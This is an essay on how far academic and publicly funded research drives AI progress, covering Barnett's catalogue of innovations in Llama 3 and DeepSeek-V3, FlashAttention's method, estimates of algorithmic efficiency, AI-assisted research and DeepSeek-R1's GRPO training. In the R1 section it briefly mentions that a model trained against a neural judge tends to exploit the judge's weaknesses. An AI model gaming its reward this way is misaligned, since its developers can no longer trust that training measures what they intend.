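Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded, is common in arguments for research funding. In the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann defend federal research with examples such as ChatGPT, AlphaFold and self-driving cars. They also cite Roland and Shiman's book for the claim that a programme of more than $1 billion seeded academic research in parallel computing and AI hardware. But the book concludes that the programme failed in its central aim, and most of the money went to industry.

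The choice of examples can greatly change how well research funding appears to pay off. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. Suppose an agency with that failure rate makes 100 grants of $1 million each. Eighty-five produce nothing, 14 return $2 million each, and one returns $400 million. The best grant returned $400 per dollar, but the whole portfolio returned $428 million on $100 million, or $4.28 per dollar. If someone else would have made the big discovery a few years later, and only a quarter of its value came from having it early, the portfolio's return falls to $1.28 per dollar.

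Whether a research programme looks like a failure also depends on when it is judged. DARPA spent about $3 million a year on speech understanding from 1971 and ended the work after five years, partly because some of its managers thought it had failed. But the National Research Council traces the leading commercial dictation software of the late 1990s directly to one of those projects. Neural networks took even longer to succeed. In 2002, Roland and Shiman mentioned them as a research trend that had lost prominence before Strategic Computing ended. A historian writing then could reasonably have counted the neural-network grants as failures.

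Japan also funded neural networks, though this effort rarely appears in histories of deep learning. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, an online encyclopedia entry and a weak source, reports that MITI followed the Fifth Generation with a neural-network project on a similar budget. This was probably the Real World Computing programme, which began in 1992 and divided its money among several approaches. It backed neural networks twelve years before CIFAR's programme began but produced no result comparable to AlexNet. A fair estimate of what neural-network grants achieved would have to include the cost of the Japanese programme.

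## Who invented the algorithms inside Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

One can start with a finished model and find out who invented its methods, rather than start with famous grants and look for their results. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for two open-weight language models from 2024: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and credited 29 to industry and seven to academics.

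A defender of research funding would probably never think of most of those seven. The catalogue is therefore a fairer sample of what universities contribute than a list of famous breakthroughs, although it still includes only ideas that worked.

### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models of their time and both companies had described their training in detail. He read the reports on them and on three predecessors (LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2) and listed the methods the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

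For each method, he added up the operations in every training run described in the original paper, including tests that remove one component to see how much it matters. He also recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). The runs for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, totaled 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. Not every paper gives enough detail for these figures, and 13 of the 36 entries have no hardware figure.

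These are the seven academic entries:

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Operations in experiments | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives groups of threads on one chip different jobs | Negligible | 4.5 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common pieces of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Keeps weights small during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
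| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps signals between layers at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Reduces memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Divides one long text among many chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Finishes training on the best data | 1.25 × 10²³ | Not given |

Academics produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since then. The numbers are small, and developers tend to cite their own work, as Barnett points out. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3. Without those five, the academic share of the whole catalogue rises from 19% to 23%, so this bias doesn't explain much of industry's lead.

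Barnett also assigns each paper to a single sector, which hides joint work. He counts an 8-bit arithmetic method as industry work, though its lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington at the time.

### How FlashAttention works

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) use information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with every key to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs a table of a million weights, and doubling the text's length quadruples the table's size.

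Moving this table to and from main memory takes longer than calculating it. The main memory of an Nvidia A100 chip holds at least 40 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes a second. The fast memory next to its processors transfers about 19 terabytes a second but holds only around 20 megabytes in total. Standard software writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values.

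Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided writing the table to main memory at all. Their program loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, compares it with a block of queries, updates some running totals and discards the scores. The difficulty is that each weight depends on every score in its row, so it seems impossible to calculate any of them before seeing the whole row. But the output for one token is a fraction:

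output = (e^s₁ × v₁ + e^s₂ × v₂ + …) ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

Here s is a score and v is the matching value. The numerator and denominator are both sums, so a program can add them up one block at a time. Suppose three tokens have values of 10, 20 and 30, and their e^s terms are 1, 3 and 4. A first block with the first two tokens gives a numerator of 70 and a denominator of 4. The second block adds 120 and 4, so the output is 190 ÷ 8 = 23.75, the same as if the program had processed the whole row at once.

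The e^s terms can become too large for the computer to store, so the program subtracts the largest score so far, m, from every score. If a later block contains a larger score, the program multiplies its earlier sums by e^(m_old − m_new) to put everything on the same scale. This scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels out. FlashAttention therefore gives the same results as ordinary attention, except for rounding differences.

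Dao and colleagues recalculate the attention weights in fast memory for backpropagation instead of storing them. In a test with a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2, this raised the number of arithmetic operations from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

Attention is only part of a training run, so the overall gain was smaller. On eight A100s, Dao and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days for the popular Hugging Face software and 4.7 days for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. All three versions predicted text equally well. For another model, BERT, training time fell only from 20 minutes with Nvidia's record-setting code to 17.4. That code was better tuned, and the texts were shorter, so faster attention saved less time. A recent survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026),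 reports a typical speed-up of two to three times over standard attention software. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the text's length.

Dao and colleagues could also train on longer texts. Their small GPT-2 took 3.6 days to train on passages four times as long, still less time than Megatron-LM needed for the shorter passages, and it made better predictions.

FlashAttention doesn't fit neatly into the formula for effective compute. It uses slightly more operations, so it looks like a small loss when measured in FLOP, but it lets the same chips do more training in a day. A firm using Megatron-LM would have needed roughly 70% more chips to match it on the small GPT-2. Public research can therefore raise the compute factor too, without anyone buying hardware.

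### Who paid

Academic innovations are not necessarily publicly funded. Dao and colleagues thank the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research, and they acknowledge a Defense Department fellowship. They also thank more than twenty companies, including Intel, Microsoft, Google and Facebook. We can't tell from such a list how much each of them paid.

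The grants don't appear to have been intended to speed up attention. One naval grant was for "Unifying Weak Supervision" and another for non-Euclidean geometry in machine learning, and none of the listed titles mentions attention or chip memory. This supports giving good researchers flexible funding, because an agency that had funded only work on the stated topics might not have got FlashAttention.

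The public share is clearer for AdamW. Training software often shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which helps a network handle new data. Adam, a popular training method, gives each weight its own step size, so the usual way of adding shrinkage shrank some weights more than others. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) created AdamW by applying the shrinkage separately, and reduced errors on two image tests by about 15%. They acknowledge funding from the European Research Council, the German Research Foundation and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and none from companies. Within a year, OpenAI, an American company, used this publicly funded method in its first GPT model, released in 2018.

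Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted byte-pair encoding from a 1994 data-compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. An EU grant paid for part of the project, and the researchers worked with Samsung's research institute in Poland. Their program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. Whole words gave them a German vocabulary of 1.75 million items, too many for a network to handle, and single characters made the text 5.5 times as long. Byte-pair encoding needed 63,000 items and made the text 12% longer. Sennrich also helped invent RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, removed a step from an existing method and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

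Public money therefore contributed to all three of the innovations with known funders. It's less clear how much sooner it made them available. Two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, had published a memory-saving form of exact attention in December 2021, less than six months before FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues thank them for discussing it, and built their own program on code from Nvidia. With both companies working on the problem, someone would probably have produced a fast exact version within a year or two without public money. AdamW is a small correction that many people could have made once they noticed the fault. It's harder to guess when warp specialization would have appeared, since its inventors developed it for combustion simulations, ten years before DeepSeek used it.

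### What the innovations cost

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute. Most of these divide a training run among many chips without changing its result, so a short test is enough to show that they work. That test can still require many chips. Nvidia's researchers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, to test one such method.

For the others, Barnett found that the operations used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so spending on the experiments behind an innovation nearly doubled annually. Meta's multi-token prediction, a training method from 2024, took over 40,000 times as many operations as byte-pair encoding did in 2015.

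Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether governments could slow progress by restricting compute. He found that either limiting developers to eight H100s or limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

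This suggests that even a small amount of public compute could support important algorithm research. Eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could repeat the FlashAttention experiments in just over two days. Of the 23 innovations with hardware figures, 14 fit within the eight-H100 limit. But companies invented nine of those 14, including the transformer, so a lack of chips can't be the only reason universities didn't invent them first. A company under Barnett's caps would still have experienced staff and knowledge of what fails at scale, which a university wouldn't gain by receiving eight chips.

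Small compute allocations will also achieve less over time. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that use non-negligible compute will need about 10²⁴ operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about ten years to perform that many operations, while 1,000 would take a month. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000. Harvard had bought 384, and the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600. A public supercomputer could fill this gap if it gave a few projects a thousand chips for a month instead of dividing its time evenly among all applicants.

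### Costs and methods that Barnett could not count

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, because the computation used on failed ideas could not be counted. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 ideas for each one that works, and each idea needs the same amount of computation. Finding something like FlashAttention would then take eight H100s about six weeks instead of two days, which a university could still manage. Finding something like DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, whose published experiments took 1.56 × 10²³ operations, would take the same eight H100s about 30 years.

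Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced each method, and many of those papers don't test it at scale. This weakens the case for small grants of computing time but strengthens the case for large ones, because a university that can't run large-scale tests depends on a company choosing to run them.

But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett notes that the inventors could probably have managed with less computing power, so his figures don't show the minimum an innovation requires.

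The biggest gap in Barnett's analysis is the closed laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so nobody outside knows how many of their methods came from universities. They probably use several of the seven methods, since these are published, but their own secret inventions would lower the academic share. Barnett also left out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

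An earlier count by company is good evidence of Google's importance, but it doesn't measure the share that universities contributed. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the innovations in the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. They credited Google with 14 of 26, OpenAI with five and Meta with three. The ten models had adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. But the researchers wanted to compare companies, so they excluded every innovation that came only from academics, such as Adam, the method that AdamW improves. They also warn that their choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary.

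### Why universities lose AI researchers

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented in *Science* in 2023 how far AI research had moved into industry. *Study*, Eastwood's article from MIT's business school, reports that companies were by then producing the year's largest models 96% of the time. About 70% of people with AI doctorates took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Since 2006, companies had increased their hiring of AI research faculty eightfold, while the number at universities had stayed roughly flat.

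Academics still write most of the papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI preprints (papers posted online before formal review) by where their authors worked. Of the 2025 preprints they could classify, 65% had only academic authors, 9% had only company authors and 26% had both. The academic-only share was 62% in 2021, so it hasn't fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Over a third of the 2025 preprints had no clear affiliation, but the researchers checked 50 of these by hand and found that most were also academic.

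But the number of papers is a weak measure of influence. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) counted 25 state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams. They also found that academic papers combined ideas from more unusual sources, which they treat as a sign of novelty, though it may be a poor guide to whether an idea is good. Universities seem to contribute more through methods than through models, since they produced 19% of the innovations Barnett counted and only 7% of these models.

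Klyman and colleagues claim that academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies. That is defensible up to AlexNet, but hard to reconcile with Barnett's catalogue, in which even the transformer comes from Google.

The best recent evidence on where AI researchers work comes from a study of 42,000 of them in the United States, which the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. If that split roughly holds for the inventors in Barnett's catalogue, industry produced about twice as many innovations per researcher as universities did. But the catalogue has only seven academic entries, so some of the difference could be chance.

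Pay is an obvious reason to leave universities. In 2015 dollars, earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million between 2001 and 2019, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Most of the increase in departures came from young researchers, who went largely to big, established companies. Klyman and colleagues argue that access to chips also draws people away. This is plausible, but salaries and computing budgets grew at the same time and in the same companies, so their effects are hard to separate. If pay matters more, a public supercomputer will do little to keep people at universities.

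After moving permanently to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed far more patents. This needn't slow the most advanced AI work, because someone who joins a leading laboratory can test ideas on thousands of chips and the company can use the results immediately. But other developers may have to rediscover them. If the FlashAttention team had worked for one of those companies, DeepSeek and Meta might have had to invent the algorithm themselves.

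## How much of AI progress comes from algorithms

Barnett's catalogue lists AdamW and the transformer as one entry each, although the transformer saved far more compute. Counting inventions therefore can't measure how much algorithmic improvements have contributed to AI progress, or how much faster progress would be if public research produced more of them.

### Why estimates range from 1.6x to 60x a year

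The most widely used estimate, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists newer estimates of 3.5x and 10x a year for all of training, including the stages after pretraining. The higher one is also by Ho. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher range of 16x to 60x a year for 2023–2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower figure of about 1.6x a year, with the data and model size held fixed.

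Matching a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $390,000 in two years if algorithmic efficiency improves 1.6x a year, and less than $300 if it improves 60x a year.

Much of the gap arises because the researchers measured different things. For each level of capability, MIRI selected the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, then fitted a line through those records. This measures catch-up progress by the most efficient developers, which tends to be much faster than the average developer's progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* omits many proprietary models, and a few outliers such as Grok 3 affect its results, as its author acknowledges in the comments. He expects the missing models to make his estimate too low.

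People use "algorithmic progress" to mean both cheaper training and cheaper inference (running a finished model). The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that inference has become cheaper mainly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model improves whenever the large one does, even if nobody has found a better way to train from scratch.

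The same post describes nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post's author, who says he is no expert, guesses at the causes:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

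The gain from algorithmic progress is 5x, or 26% a year, if only the learning algorithm counts, and 100x, or nearly a doubling in efficiency every year, if everything except hardware counts. The individual factors are guesses, but any estimate of algorithmic progress depends on what it counts as algorithmic.

### Many small gains and two large ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains of about 22,000x over eleven years that Ho and colleagues had found to particular innovations. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

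| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.87x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original method | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used inside each layer | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of the older LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05x |
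| AdamW instead of Adam | Negligible |

RMSNorm and AdamW are two of the seven academic innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and neither saved much compute here over the method it replaced. Counting only operations understates their value, because RMSNorm also shortens running time and several of these changes make training more stable.

The gains don't simply multiply, either. Gundlach and colleagues expected four of the changes together to make a transformer 3.43 times more efficient, but reversing all four made it only 1.33 times less efficient. They suspect that an old component performs unusually badly alongside modern ones that weren't designed to work with it, so testing each change separately exaggerates its benefit.

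The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered much more. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes much more compute to reach.

In these experiments, loss fell towards a minimum of about 1.9 according to a power law:

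loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^−α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the LSTM's extra compute grows:

LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute ∝ (transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ (transformer compute)^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, so eight tenfold increases multiply it by more than a thousand.

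The other scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute differently between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and text should grow about equally, so 100 times more compute would increase both about tenfold.

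Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the compute frontier of 2025. The total gain over an LSTM was 21,400x. Transformers contributed 846x and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10x. Because gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms:

log(846 × 10) ÷ log(21,400) ≈ 0.91

Two innovations thus account for 91% of the gain, and everything else they considered adds up to only about 2.5x.

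This result relies on extrapolating to roughly a million times the compute of the study's largest runs. The original estimate of the total gain for 2023 was 6,930x, and the revised estimate is 3,360x. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the two innovations still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

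If scale matters this much, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if developers kept using one modern transformer design and only made their training runs larger, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by 63% a year.

### What a small laboratory can see

Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much the Chinchilla correction helps at any amount of compute. The benefit is about 1% at 10¹⁹ FLOP and more than ninefold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed could finish the smaller training run in under an hour, but the larger one would take two years. A university group that tested the correction on one such machine could easily have concluded that it didn't matter.

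A group with little compute can still look for a trend. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. But they couldn't check whether the trend continued at scales a million times larger, which a company would want to know before risking an expensive training run on a new design.

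Both of the large gains came from companies. That fits the pattern in Barnett's catalogue, though it doesn't prove academics couldn't have found them.

### How much shared methods contributed

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate methods from compute using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Thompson also worked on the Gundlach study, but the evidence here is different: scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They fitted this equation:

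ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side converts the score to log-odds, which keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%. The period term captures improvements shared across the field, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantages, such as better data. The remainder covers differences between individual models.

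The period effect for the latest models, relative to the earliest, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 converts it into powers of ten of compute:

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) = 10^0.88 ≈ 7.5

A developer in the earliest period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one in the latest period, which began in July 2024. Meanwhile the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On a logarithmic scale, shared progress makes up this much of the two together:

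log₁₀ 7.5 ÷ (log₁₀ 7.5 + log₁₀ 5,000) = 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 3.70) ≈ 19%

Doubling the rate of shared progress would therefore make this measure improve about a fifth faster, so a year's improvement would take roughly ten months. That doubling would square the gain over the same period, from 7.5x to 56x. It's hard to imagine any public research programme achieving that, so a fifth is a generous upper limit on how much such research could have sped up frontier progress through shared methods.

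The 19% figure is rough. Among the 122 models from major developers, the estimated shared gain is only 2.2x and not statistically significant, which would lower the share to 9%. For the larger half of those models, the estimate is 51x, which would raise the share to 32%. In the full sample, all of the gain appeared by the middle period. Progress probably didn't stop in 2024, so this suggests the data can't measure its timing well.

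OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute either, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the share would be about 25%. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

The bigger omissions are reasoning models, which the researchers left out because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering, and most of the recent gains from post-training, which came after their sample ends. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If we count that as another shared gain, the algorithmic share rises from 19% to about 34%. A new approach can therefore matter more than years of small improvements, so 19% is not a safe upper limit on the contribution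 of research that might produce one.

The 19% algorithmic share also excludes software such as FlashAttention, which gets more training out of the same chips, and methods for dividing a training run among thousands of machines. Both helped make such large runs possible, but they appear in these data only as growth in compute.

Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjustment for guessing, needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold. The same data can therefore give 7.5x for typical models and 50x or 8,000x for record-holders. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and then distilling from it. The compute figure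 appears to leave out the larger model's training, so it understates the compute needed to build Minitron from scratch.

### Researchers, compute and harder problems

If chips and researchers are good substitutes, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips by hiring people to think harder about which experiments to run. If they are complements, new researchers mostly wait for chips. A government that funds more doctoral students without giving them computing time would therefore get good value only if the two are substitutes.

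Nobody knows which view is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Leading laboratories increased their staff two- or threefold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3x a year, so there are few examples of one growing without the other. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. That may show that experiments are essential, or only that OpenAI had plenty of chips.

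Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing time, which would be expensive for a company. A public funder could do something similar fairly cheaply. It could use a lottery to give some grant holders extra computing time and others money for another researcher, then compare their results after two years.

More research may also bring diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that in a range of industries, research effort has risen while the progress from each unit of effort has fallen. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can still accelerate if enough people work in parallel and share their results so that others needn't repeat the work.

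AI seems to follow a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at AI companies roughly tripled each year, and Ho and colleagues' estimate is that algorithmic efficiency tripled too. The ratio of these growth rates, which they call the return to research, is therefore about 1:

return to research = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

In their model, a permanent 10% increase in the whole field's research effort would therefore eventually make methods 10% more efficient than they would otherwise be. In the example at the start, a gain of that size was worth just under two weeks. Permanently raising the growth rate would require research effort to grow faster every year, which would be very hard for a government to sustain.

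### When AI does some of the research

AI systems can now do part of this work, so research effort can grow without more people. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research. In simplified form, the condition is:

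return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch index. From past models, they estimate that a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute adds about 6.5 points, so ten times more compute adds about 15. They assume better algorithms have the same effect. With a return to research of 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, so each additional index point must increase research effort by about 15%.

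Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, well below the threshold, and the staff probably overestimated their gain. But this figure is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before supports this view, although it doesn't show that progress could keep accelerating without more compute.

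A loop below the threshold would still amplify additional research. At 9% a point, each improvement in methods leads to a further one about 0.56 times as large, so the total improvement is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original. A permanent 10% increase in research effort would then eventually make methods about 24% more efficient instead of 10%. This amplification makes publicly funded research more valuable if its results reach the laboratories with the best models, but it applies to the firms' own research too.

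Evidence on how well AI systems do this research is mixed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But when METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents quickly found cheap improvements, then made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed.

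Scale-dependent methods could also break the loop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

Suppose algorithms are at 100 and compute is at 10. Compute is the limit, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling algorithm quality changes nothing. Doubling compute raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. If real AI progress worked like this, neither AI researchers nor public grants could speed it up much without larger training runs.

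Real progress is less extreme. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs mainly because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. People or AI systems with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to improve small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

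## DeepSeek-R1 and the effect of open-weight releases

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but published little about its training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining its training method. A Chinese hedge fund finances DeepSeek, so R1 isn't an example of public funding. But a government considering funding open models needs to know whether releasing them speeds up AI progress, and R1 is the best recent case to study.

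### Training on checkable answers

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model questions with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right, whatever steps it took. Developers had often taught models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions written by people. A maths answer scored 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its final answer. The researchers didn't use a second neural network as a judge for these tasks, because in long training runs a model tends to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

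Getting an easy question right is no great achievement, so the training program needs something to compare each reward with. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network, often as large as the main one, to predict the reward. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no such network. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the program compares each one with the rest of the group:

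advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If 12 answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of only +0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

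DeepSeek trained its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. During this training, nobody taught it to check its work. But DeepSeek had already trained V3-Base on many worked solutions from the web, including some generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned to do so from them.

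R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek had the resulting model solve a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on both sets. In a last round of reinforcement learning, it also used a model trained to score answers to reward helpful and harmless ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that this reward came late because the model's reasoning had to be solid before it could safely learn from a less reliable reward.

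DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning. Four of the six started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama, so DeepSeek built on other companies' releases as well as adding its own. DeepSeek also used vLLM, free software that began at the University of California, Berkeley, to generate answers during training.

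### Results and cost

The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and with the full version of OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
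| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

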